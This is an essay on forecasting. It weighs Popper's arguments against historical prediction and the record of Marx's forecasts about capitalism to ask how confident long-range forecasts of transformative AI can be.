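# Can theories of historical trajectory justify confident long-range AI forecasts?

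## Laws, trends and Popper's argument against predicting history

Theories of historical trajectory are accounts of where human societies are heading and what drives them there. Karl Marx thought economic forces would carry societies through capitalism to communism. The modernisation theorists of the mid-twentieth century thought economic development brings democracy. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly. They take a pattern that has held for decades or centuries, such as growth in the economy or in computing power, and extend it to a date at which AI transforms the world. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect.

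Can reasoning of this kind justify much confidence? Many of the older forecasts have come due, and their record is evidence. But there is also a philosophical argument that the whole enterprise is impossible, and if it is sound the record hardly matters. It comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, who set it out in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first in articles of 1944 and 1945 and then in a book of 1957. By "historicism" Popper meant the belief that history follows discoverable laws from which one can foretell its future course. (Historians generally use the word for something else.)

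### A forecast about capitalism and a forecast about AI

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Marx predicted that the factories and new technologies of capitalism would prove incompatible with capitalism itself, and that capitalism's flaws would inevitably lead to revolution and then to a communist society. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made a forecast of similar scale in a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* describes the paper as part science fiction and part "secular prophecy".

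Each man predicted, without qualification, an outcome for humanity as a whole. Marx had a theory of why class conflict must bring capitalism down, but he gave no date. Vinge gave a date and relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. Elsewhere in the paper he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that is much easier to check than any of Marx's.

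### Laws, trends and scores

A law here means a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a statement that some quantity has moved in a given direction over a given period. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints a passage in which Popper explains the use of laws with the example of a thread. The law is that every thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound. The initial conditions, as Popper called them, are that this thread has that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. From the law and the initial conditions together, one can deduce that the thread breaks. But a trend such as "world population has grown for three centuries" only describes what happened during one period, so nothing about the next century follows from it.

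A conditional forecast has the form "if X holds, Y will follow", while an unconditional forecast has the form "Y will happen". Popper held that the ordinary predictions of science are conditional, such as the prediction that water will boil if it is heated enough. Similarly, an economist can predict that shortages, controlled prices and weak punishment will together produce a black market, without saying whether any country is about to combine them.

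Many forecasters now attach probabilities to their predictions. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that alone does not show that she was wrong. But we can check her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events to which she gave a 70% chance will have happened. A common measure for individual forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

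Suppose a forecaster considers ten new technologies, states the same probability for each that it will exist by 2030, and sees six of the ten arrive. Her average score depends on how confident she was:

| Probability stated each time | Score for each arrival | Score for each failure | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
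| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

At 90% she scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, even though most of the technologies arrived. In general, if a forecaster gives every event probability p and a fraction q of them happen, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Saying that an event will "inevitably" happen amounts to giving it a probability of 1, which receives the maximum penalty if the event doesn't happen. Theorists of history are hard to score this way, though, because nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, and a theory of history may supply only one or two, due long after its author's death. Vague forecasts are also hard to score. Vinge's window closes in 2030, but scoring his forecast requires deciding what counts as superhuman intelligence, and it is unclear how to tell whether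 the human era has ended if humans are still alive.

### Trends and their conditions

Popper first objects that historicists mistake trends for laws. He did not deny that trends exist or that knowing about them is useful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his view, a trend itself needs explaining, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. A trend therefore cannot support an unconditional prediction. Popper's example was Marx's trend towards an ever greater accumulation of the means of production. He remarked that we should hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population, and a population might shrink for non-economic reasons. Finding out what a trend depends on requires repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear. Popper thought historicists were so attached to their favourite trends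 that they "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

Scientists test a supposed law on new cases. Popper argued that human history is a single process that has happened only once, so there are no new cases on which to test a law of history. Similarly, someone who has only ever seen one caterpillar will not foresee that it will become a butterfly, however carefully they watch it develop.

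Popper's logical point holds, since a curve entails nothing beyond its last data point. But in the passage that Farnam Street quotes, he also says outright that explained trends exist and that they persist as long as certain initial conditions do. So a forecaster who can say what drives a trend, and can check whether the driver is still at work, is making a conditional forecast rather than mistaking a trend for a law. The caterpillar argument is weaker. Humanity has only one history, but that history contains many states, industries and technologies, and someone who claims that states with certain features tend to collapse can test the claim on the next state that has them. Popper partly granted this too. He thought that new religions and new tyrannies arise in somewhat repetitive ways, and that a student of history might foresee them to a limited degree.

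Philosophers have contested this part of the case for decades. *Marx, Popper, and 'historicism'*, a 1972 article, rejected Popper's arguments. Peter Urbach's 1978 reply in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* challenged all of Popper's arguments against historicism, under a title questioning whether any of them is valid. By 1985 Urbach was writing about "good and bad arguments" against it. Hudelson, whose 1980 reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objected that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist, or that we could not know them if they did. He also denied that Marx had confused trends with laws. Hudelson seems to be right on the first point. The distinction between trends and laws does not show that there are no laws, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found one.

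### Why astronomers can predict eclipses

Historicists could reply that astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without being called prophets, so a mature social science should be able to predict revolutions.

Popper answered that scientists derive unconditional predictions from conditional ones by adding the information that the condition holds. For example, a physician who knows that scarlet fever causes a certain rash can predict the rash once she has diagnosed scarlet fever. This is very hard to do over long periods, because the conditions have to keep holding until the predicted event occurs. According to Popper, one can rely on that only in systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", meaning that nothing outside interferes, the system keeps working the same way, and it keeps returning to similar states. The solar system comes close because vast empty space surrounds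 it. Such systems are rare even in nature, and modern society is not one of them.

This argument explains well why predicting eclipses is a bad model for predicting revolutions, but it is weaker as an argument that predicting history is impossible, because isolation and stationarity come in degrees. Even an eclipse forecast tacitly assumes that no large body will come from outside the solar system and disturb the moon, though this assumption is so safe that nobody states it. Societies differ from planets in how likely such conditions are to hold and for how long. Richard McDonough (2021) illustrates the time scale in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. Given a precise description of the American economy in January 2016 and of a particular tax cut, an economist might say with fair confidence that the economy will grow by 2 or 3% over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes.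 She could not say the same about the next ten years, let alone the next fifty or a hundred.

*The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) calls clauses like "barring catastrophes" normalcy conditions and finds one in the work of G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended a version of Marx's theory of history. Cohen held that societies normally tend to develop their productive forces, so a meteor that wiped out all human society would not count against his theory, which covers only meteor-free conditions. That exemption is reasonable, and explanations outside fundamental physics commonly include a clause of this sort. But a forecaster who may decide after the event which circumstances were abnormal can explain away any failed forecast. The clause is acceptable only if she specifies beforehand which circumstances would count as abnormal.

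### Knowing today what we shall know tomorrow

Popper himself thought that these arguments showed historicism to be a poor method and stopped short of refuting it. The refutation came in the preface to the 1957 book. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method allows us to predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
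3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, that is, no science of historical development that does for society what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. So the historicist is aiming at something that nobody can have.

The argument depends on the second statement. Popper found it convincing even without a proof, because if knowledge grows, we cannot have today what we will only learn tomorrow. He also believed he could prove it. The proof, in his later book *The Open Universe*, is meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). To predict the result of a calculation it has yet to perform, the predictor would have to perform it, and by then the result is no longer in the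 future. Popper extended this to societies of predictors who exchange their results. Vaden Masrani reports in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing, who had described it to him in about 1950.

Masrani also quotes a more vivid version by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the first describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it.

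The first premise is hard to deny, especially for AI, where the predicted event is itself an advance in knowledge. The second premise has drawn most of the criticism. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* contends that it is true only by definition. Popper counts as "future knowledge" only what people will know later and do not know now, so of course we know none of it now. But this leaves open how much of it there will be and whether any of it will matter. The article compares a professor who tells his class that they are bound to get stuck somewhere in the exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers he does not know. This is true of such questions, but it does not show that the exam contains any.

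The charge is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument less than one might expect. The same article grants that unforeseen discoveries have always shaped history and probably will again. If this claim replaces the logical premise, Popper's argument still works, but its conclusion is only very probable. The argument then rests on experience, so it allows for degrees and exceptions. Popper's defenders also need to answer the article's point that being unable to foresee all the important developments in history doesn't mean we can't foresee any of them, and the fall of capitalism might be one we can foresee.

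Another reply accepts that we cannot know the content of a future discovery but denies that a forecaster needs to. One can predict that a problem will be solved without having the solution. In the first years of the twentieth century, some people expected television without knowing how to build a set. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger defended prediction in the social sciences in 1975 by distinguishing types of future knowledge. Some such distinction seems unavoidable, because a person who predicts that physicists will one day have a theory uniting gravity with quantum mechanics makes a forecast about knowledge without having to know the theory.

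Popper's proof does not exclude forecasts of this type either. It applies to a predictor trying to work out the exact content of its own later results, not to forecasts of rough features or probabilities. For example, a computer cannot print the answer to a long calculation before working it out, but an engineer watching it can still say that it will finish by noon, or that it has a one in ten chance of crashing.

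The television reply also has limits. It works only when somebody already has the idea of the invention. People described television and thinking machines before anyone could build them, but the stone-age forecaster had no idea of the wheel. Even when the idea exists, the reply gives neither a date nor the consequences. The date depends on how many unknown steps remain. If existing methods with more computing power suffice for transformative AI, there may be few such steps, and forecasters can say something about the pace. If transformative AI needs a concept that nobody has yet formed, MacIntyre's story applies to that concept. As for consequences, people who expected television did not necessarily know how it would affect elections.

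McDonough offers another way around Popper's argument in defence of Oswald Spengler, whose *The Decline of the West* foretold the decay of Western civilisation. Popper's second premise covers only "rational or scientific" methods. McDonough argues that it therefore defeats Marx, who claimed to have a science, but not Spengler, who claimed an intuitive feeling for the destiny of cultures. This reading of the premise is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to justify a degree of confidence to other people, since a feeling of destiny gives them nothing to examine.

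### Masrani and his critics

A recent dispute over the proof concerns longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-run future is among the most important things we can do. In the last of a series of essays against longtermism, Masrani claims that Popper proved in 1957 that nobody can predict the future of humanity. He sees longtermists as modern historicists who believe that a superintelligence is coming and that our task is to ease its arrival.

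He had already appealed to Popper in the first essay, and Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to that essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel granted that Popper may be right in some technical sense of "predict", but argued that this cannot be the sense that matters for planning. We plan for the climate of 2100, even though its effects on people will depend on future batteries, future politics and other things that Popper would call unpredictable. If climate policy can rely on conditional forecasts, Daniel argued, so can AI policy. For example, one can forecast what computing power equal to a human brain's will cost by a given year if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continues. Forecasting misaligned AI may be harder than forecasting the climate, but Daniel thought the two differ "in degree, not in kind".

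Masrani argues that AI forecasts differ in kind from forecasts in astronomy and climate science because they rely on trends rather than laws. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to return in mid-2061 because they have the law of gravitation and need only weak additional assumptions. Climate scientists have the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which gives how much more water vapour air can hold as it warms. AI forecasters have Moore's law, which is a trend despite its name, and trends stop. For example, a child who grows from one foot tall at age one to two feet at age two will not keep growing a foot a year.

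Masrani is right about Moore's law, and the contrast is real, but it does not divide the two subjects as neatly as he needs. Physics can be used to calculate how much warming follows from a given quantity of greenhouse gas, but forecasting how warm 2100 will be also requires estimating how much people will emit, which depends on trends and guesses. Masrani's own evidence also supports this point. He cites a 2008 survey, reported by the statistician Nate Silver, in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing and 84% that humans were responsible, but only 19% thought that climate models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years out. Confidence ranges from near certainty to very little within a single science that rests on the same laws, so the difference between the two subjects looks like one of degree.

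Masrani has the stronger argument in another exchange. Daniel had argued that planning only around the well-defined and predictable parts of the future leads to books like *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, which have a poor record. Masrani answers that these books make the opposite mistake, because they extrapolate a trend as if it were a law.

One of Masrani's critics pointed out that you can make probabilistic statements about future knowledge. Before tossing a coin, for example, you can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute you will know it landed heads. The reply was that this predicts only that you will know something, not what you will know. That may be enough to defend Popper, but it undermines the attack on AI timelines, because a timeline also predicts only that something will exist by a certain date. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an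 example of a completely nonsensical prediction (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task). The prediction may have been poorly supported, but it has a deadline and is either true or false, and no theorem about self-prediction determines which.

Masrani's more telling point is that probabilities do not justify a forecast that has no other support. He expects longtermists to reply that they differ from earlier historicists because they use expected values, and he does not find this convincing. His example is a set of scenarios from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* estimates the number of future people by multiplying a number of centuries by a number of lives per century. The estimates range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital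 minds fill the Milky Way. Masrani calls this making one mistake six times. The range of thirty-one orders of magnitude arguably reflects how little anyone knows, but attaching probabilities to the estimates still does not make them evidence.

Masrani's last essay cites a remark that carries more weight than Popper's proof. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of forecasting accuracy, says there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can see ten years ahead, apart from stating the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. This finding is about forecasters' track record, so it could change if someone collected and scored enough long-range forecasts, but it is much harder to dispute than a theorem whose scope is contested. Before Masrani wrote the essay, Daniel had agreed on the forum that the discussion of climate change seems considerably better grounded than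 the discussion of AI safety. A participant who was trying to mediate had explained that nobody had yet observed the kind of AI the arguments were about. Daniel still held that the difference was one of degree, which Masrani's essay rejects.

### The Singularity between prediction and prophecy

Popper also distinguished prophecies from technological predictions, and this distinction fits AI better than the one between laws and trends. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because people can do nothing to stop the typhoon. Popper did not object to technological predictions, such as that a shelter will withstand a typhoon only if it is built in a certain way. People can learn from such a prediction what they can bring about and how.

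The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and events pass beyond our understanding. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of it in a "border zone" between what Popper called technological prediction and prophecy. Engineers would make the Singularity, so a claim about what it would take to build one is a technological prediction. But many writers on the subject also treat it as the natural result of the whole development of human knowledge, or of history itself, and that is a prophecy in Popper's sense. The idea is also odd because the Singularity is supposed to be a product of human ingenuity and yet mark the permanent limits of human reason. After a reading of novels by Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling, the article ends up more sceptical than Popper was about our ability to understand our own history.

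A single forecast can combine a technical claim with a claim about human choices. Engineers can test whether a machine with a given amount of computing power, trained in a given way, will have a particular ability by building it. But engineering knowledge can't support the claim that such machines are coming whatever anyone decides, because that depends on what people choose to do.

### What the argument excludes and what it permits

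Popper said that his argument counts only against forecasts of the parts of history that new knowledge might affect, and that economists and others can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. With the corrections above, the argument rules out describing discoveries that nobody has yet made and being certain about any distant outcome that such discoveries could change. It therefore rules out Marx's "inevitably" and Vinge's unqualified "will", and even a smooth long-run curve does not justify either word.

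It permits a forecast with its conditions on show, including the forecast that a trend will continue as long as its known causes do. It also permits a probability for an unconditional claim, provided that the forecaster gets there honestly. Popper's physician knew that her patient had scarlet fever. A forecaster of AI seldom knows that her conditions will hold, so she has to weigh them:

P(Y) = P(Y if X) × P(X) + P(Y if not X) × P(not X).

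Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain year if computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and a 10% chance if it does not. If she thinks continued growth is as likely as not, her forecast should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 45%. Or suppose she thinks the outcome requires three conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then about 51%, and the outcome is less likely than that if the three conditions are not sufficient.

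## Marx's forecast of the end of capitalism

Marx's "inevitably" was the conclusion of a long argument, most of whose steps we can check separately. The argument starts from historical materialism, the theory that how a society produces goods shapes its law, politics and ideas, and that changes in production drive history. Marx summarised the theory in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). In this theory, the productive forces are roughly the tools, machines, skills and knowledge with which people produce. The relations of production are the economic relations between those people, above all who owns what and who works for whom.

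### How capitalism was supposed to end

According to the preface, property relations at first help the productive forces to develop. Later the forces outgrow them, the relations turn into "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought this had already happened once. In *The Principles of Communism*, a draft programme written in 1847 and first published in 1914, he argued that manufacturing could not grow under feudal and guild property and so created modern private property. He expected big industry to outgrow private property in turn.

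Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that capitalism would bring about its own end "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". In his account, large firms ruin small ones, so capital collects in fewer and fewer hands ("One capitalist always kills many"). Production comes to depend on large groups of workers using machines that no one can operate alone. Workers' misery grows, but so do their numbers, and factory work brings them together and trains them to act in common. Eventually they seize the property of the few remaining owners. He expected this to be much quicker and less violent than the birth of capitalism, in which a few people had dispossessed the many.

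Engels was more specific in the 1847 draft. He argued that the price of labour, like that of any commodity, equals its cost of production, so wages tend toward the minimum workers need to stay alive. He thought this would hold more strictly as big industry spread. He expected revolution to come at the same time in England, America, France and Germany, and to advance fastest in England, which had the most developed industry, and slowest in Germany.

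### The falling rate of profit

Marx also thought capitalism would undermine the profits that keep it going. He held that only living labour creates new value, while machines and materials pass on the value they already have. Let c be what a capitalist spends on machines and materials, v what he spends on wages, and s the surplus value, the value workers add beyond their wages. The rate of profit is s/(c + v).

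In *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx gives an example in which 100 workers receive £100 a week and add £200 of value, so s is £100. Mechanisation then raises c while everything else stays the same. The first four columns below are Marx's. The last column shows the rate of profit if wages fell to nothing and the capitalist kept all £200.

| c | v | s | Rate of profit | Rate with zero wages |
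|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 66⅔% | 400% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 33⅓% | 100% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 66⅔% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 50% |

Capitalists can try to make up for mechanisation by squeezing their workers harder, but the last column shows the limit of wage cuts. Once c has reached 400, no wage cut can restore the original 66⅔% unless the workers also work longer or more intensely.

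The argument's weak point is its assumption that c must keep rising. Machines get cheaper as industry becomes more productive, and if a factory has eight times as much machinery at an eighth of the price, c has not risen. Marx acknowledges this in the chapter on counteracting influences in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, where he observes that a modern spinner works up vastly more cotton than a spinner with a wheel, but that the value of the cotton has not grown in proportion. He gives no reason why the quantity of machinery must always grow faster than its price falls. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay constant and capitalists adopt only techniques that lower their costs, the general rate of profit cannot fall. Marxists also disagree about the law. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* names Michael Heinrich as a reader of Marx who rejects it and cites others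 who have answered him.

Marx's list of counteracting influences also includes longer hours, wages below their normal level, a pool of cheap unemployed labour and foreign trade. He concluded that the law acts "only as a tendency", and that its effects become pronounced only in certain circumstances and over long periods. That is a reasonable claim about a tendency, but he did not say how long the periods are or how strong the counteracting influences can get, so no run of profit figures, however long, could show that he was wrong.

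### Checking the predictions

The argument yields at least five predictions that one can compare with the record:

1. Workers' wages stay near the minimum and their misery grows.
2. The rate of profit falls.
3. Capital collects in ever fewer hands.
4. The working class keeps growing.
5. Revolution comes first, or at least fastest, in the most industrialised countries.

Marx and Engels described wages in their own time fairly well. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated, a period he calls "Engels' pause". But between 1840 and 1900, he estimates, output per worker rose by about 90% and real wages by about 123%. Marx and Engels had extended a real trend of about forty years, which ended at about the time they made their forecast.

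Engels lived to see much of this, but in an 1885 article, reprinted in his 1892 preface to *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, he recognised a permanent improvement for only two groups, the factory hands and the members of the big trade unions. He called the union men an "aristocracy among the working-class" and thought the great mass of workers lived as badly as ever. Allen's averages suggest that the gains reached more workers than that. Some defenders of Marx answer that he meant relative misery, with workers falling behind capitalists even as their wages rise. The fall in labour's share of income in many rich countries since about 1980 gives this reading some support. But it does not fit the second half of the nineteenth century, when British wages at least kept pace with output, and it is a much weaker claim than the one in the 1847 draft.

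The evidence on profits is mixed. Allen found that the British profit rate doubled between 1800 and 1840 and then levelled off. Esteban Maito, a Marxist economist, combined estimates for fourteen countries and found a downward trend since the nineteenth century. Thomas Piketty found that the return on capital in Britain and France has mostly stayed around 4 or 5% for two centuries, but he counts houses and government bonds as capital, which Marx's theory does not cover. In the United States, profitability fell from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s and then partly recovered. Profit rates have clearly fallen for decades at a time, but whether they have fallen over the whole history of capitalism depends on what one counts. Even a long decline would not show that mechanisation had caused it.

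Marx's most accurate prediction was that capital would become more concentrated. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. However, a few firms can hold most corporate assets without a few people owning those firms. Engels expected a society of "a few Rothschilds and Vanderbilts" facing a mass of people who owned nothing but their ability to work, but in rich countries many workers came to own houses and, through pension funds, shares in big corporations.

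Whether the prediction about the working class came true also depends on how that class is defined. People who live by selling their labour now make up the large majority of working people in every rich country, as Marx and Engels expected, but factory workers' share of employment peaked in most of these countries during the twentieth century and has fallen since. Marx's forecast relied on something closer to the narrower definition, because he expected the factory to unite and organise the workers.

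### Where and when revolution came

Communist revolutions succeeded in Russia in 1917, in China in 1949 and later in Vietnam, all mostly rural countries. Cuba, which became communist after its 1959 revolution, was more urban but depended heavily on sugar exports. The industrial regions that became communist, such as East Germany, did so after the Soviet army arrived. England and America had no communist revolution, and Germany's 1918 revolution led to a parliamentary republic that left most private property alone.

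Marx partly foresaw the Russian exception. In 1881 Vera Zasulich, a Russian revolutionary, asked him whether Russia's peasant communes had to dissolve into private property before socialism was possible. Marx replied in *Karl Marx to Vera Zasulich* that he had "expressly limited" the historical inevitability of this process to Western Europe. His analysis in *Capital* gave no argument for or against the commune's survival, but his own research had convinced him that the commune could be the starting point of Russia's renewal if the harmful influences on it were first removed. In *Marx on the Centrality of the Peripheries for the Global Revolution*, Marcello Musto connects this with a view Marx shared with the Russian writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky, that some peoples could skip intermediate stages by drawing on what more advanced countries had achieved.

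In the letter, Marx limited only his claim that peasants would inevitably lose their land. He did not withdraw what he had said about the end of capitalism where it already existed, so the letter does not prove that he was no historicist, though people often cite it as proof. He and Engels did make a proper conditional forecast about Russia in the 1882 preface to the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*. They wrote that if a Russian revolution set off a workers' revolution in the West, and the two complemented each other, common ownership of land in Russia might serve as the starting point for communism. This forecast was never tested, because the Russian revolution was not followed by a workers' revolution in the West.

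The predicted dates were less accurate. In his 1845 book on the English working class, Engels expected a revolution with the crisis due in 1852 or 1853. The Spectator's *A Communistic Prophet* quoted this prediction against him when the book was reissued in 1892. He had extrapolated the date from the crises between 1825 and 1842, which seemed to come every five years. By 1892 he had concluded that the real interval had been ten years, and that even this pattern had changed after 1868.

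In 1850 Marx and Engels wrote that a new revolution would come only after a new economic crisis, but that it was "just as certain as this crisis". Two years later, Engels complained in a letter to Marx that prosperity had made the French workers "completely bourgeois", and he looked forward to a serious crash. The crash came in 1857, but no revolution came with it.

Engels admitted in his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* that "history has proved us wrong". His explanation was that capitalism still had great capacity to expand in 1848. This agrees with the 1859 preface, in which Marx says that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. But neither man offered a way to measure how much room is left, so one can always explain capitalism's survival by concluding that it still had room.

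In the same essay, Engels turned to a new trend, the growing vote of the German Social Democrats. The party won 102,000 votes in 1871 and 493,000 in 1877. Its vote dropped under a law banning its organisations, but then rose to over 1.4 million in 1890. Engels wrote that if this growth continued, the party would be the decisive power in Germany by the end of the century. It became the largest party in parliament in 1912, with about 35% of the vote, but did not govern until the empire collapsed in 1918.

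### Two ways of dealing with a failed forecast

Eduard Bernstein, a German Social Democrat and a friend of Engels, revised the theory. In a book published in 1899, he argued that the middle classes were not disappearing, small firms and farms were surviving, share ownership was spreading and crises were becoming milder. He concluded that socialists should stop waiting for a collapse and work for socialism through votes, unions and reforms. His forecast for Western Europe was much better than Marx's, but it was wrong about crises, since the worst in the history of capitalism began in 1929. The reforms also led to welfare states in which most firms remained in private hands, rather than to socialism.

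Bernstein's reforms also suggest that the original forecast failed partly because people who feared the revolution took steps to prevent it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists. This is an example of reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the events it forecasts. In Russia, the forecast instead encouraged revolution, as Lenin's party seized power believing that the course of history favored it.

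Lenin kept the theory and added to it. In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, he argued that the big banks and monopolies of the rich countries had begun to invest abroad, especially in colonies, where profits were higher. He said the workers of the West had not revolted because these firms used part of the extra profits to buy off an upper layer of workers at home. Marx had already allowed that colonial investment could raise the rate of profit, and Engels had written about this upper layer, the labour aristocracy. To explain why the revolution had come first in Russia, Lenin's followers added that the chain of world capitalism would break first at its weakest link.

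Lenin's theory serves here as an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that links a theory to a prediction. Historical materialism implies a revolution in England only when combined with assumptions such as "English capitalists have no outside source of profit that would let them raise wages". If no revolution comes, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, so the theory's defenders can keep it and change an assumption instead.

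Adding an assumption to explain a failed prediction is not wrong in itself. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This was legitimate because they could use the assumption to calculate where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. Popper complained that Marx's followers instead reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

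Lenin's hypothesis has the merit of being testable. If colonial profits kept Western workers quiet, workers in countries without colonies should have been poorer and more rebellious, and the loss of the colonies should have hurt workers in the countries that had them. But Sweden and Switzerland had no significant colonial empires, and their workers also grew richer and did not overthrow capitalism. Britain, France and the Netherlands lost most of their empires between 1945 and the mid-1960s, and wages there rose unusually fast in those years. One can reply that rich countries still exploit poor ones through trade and investment, but that is a further auxiliary hypothesis and needs its own test.

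### Cohen's defence

G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) is the most careful modern defence of historical materialism. It does not rely on the falling rate of profit or any claim about wages. Cohen argues that people are fairly rational, live in scarcity, and are clever enough to find better ways of producing things. They therefore tend to adopt and keep more productive techniques, so the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. Property relations can help or hinder this growth. Cohen's central claim is that a society has the property relations it has because they suit the development of its productive forces at their current level. When they no longer do, they eventually give way to relations that do.

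This is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects, as when a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier. It answers an old objection from Marx's critics, who said that technology cannot explain property relations because property relations influence technology. Cohen's explanation depends on that influence, since he argues that property relations last because of what they do for the productive forces.

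The main objection, which the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster pressed, is that Cohen gives no mechanism that would make a society adopt the property relations best for its productive forces. Biologists can explain birds' hollow bones by natural selection, which favoured the birds that had them. Cohen answered that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. This seems right, but Cohen has only a handful of transitions between economic systems to compare, far fewer than the thousands of species the naturalists had.

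The objection matters even more for a forecast than for an explanation of the past. Even if socialism would develop the productive forces better than capitalism does, workers would still have to know this, organise, and win against people with a great deal to lose. The fact that they would benefit does not ensure any of these. Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, separately objects that Marx's preface never defines the productive forces, to which Cohen gives first place. The term "fetter" is similarly unclear. If it means that productivity stops growing, capitalism has not yet become one. If it means that productivity grows more slowly than it would under some better system, nobody can check without that system for comparison.

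### What Marxists now forecast about AI

Marx's theory seems to fit AI well, since AI is a new productive force that might replace the wage labour on which capitalism depends. WSWS (2026), a Trotskyist news site, applies the theory directly. It argues that although Marx did not foresee AI, he identified the logic behind it, in which capital develops the powers of science and then confines them within a system of wage labour and profit. But Marxists do not broadly agree about what comes next, which suggests that the theory does not determine the forecast.

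Nicolas Villarreal expects the most dramatic change. In *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that current technology is on track for artificial general intelligence, which will bring a new phase of class struggle and the foundation of a new economic logic. He criticises other left-wing writers for dismissing AI, and points out that AI systems have recently solved well-known open problems in mathematics and broken into real computer systems. He stands by a date of 2040, which he first gave as a guess in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023). That essay argued that class struggle would decide the course of AI, rather than any inner logic of the machines.

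Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist, has mostly written about a nearer event, a financial crash and recession caused by over-investment in AI and data centres, which is the kind of crisis capitalism has survived many times. In *AI: Heading for the Holy Grail?*, from December 2026, Roberts (2026) considers the larger question of whether AI will replace human labour and even humanity. He recalls that the economist William Nordhaus, projecting the trends of a decade or more, estimated that a takeover by AI and robots was about a century away, while the leading AI companies now describe it as close.

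Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, doubts that mass automation will happen. He argues that capitalism keeps pushing down the price of labour, so people always end up cheaper than machines, as in the barely automated textile factories of Bangladesh. Marx also listed cheap labour among the reasons manual work survives. But machines have sometimes displaced cheap labour too. Engels wrote in 1892 that the power looms of Lancashire had ruined millions of low-paid Indian hand-weavers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026) differs from both Pompougnac and Villarreal in interpreting AI development as capitalism's response to a crisis, not as the start of a new way of producing.

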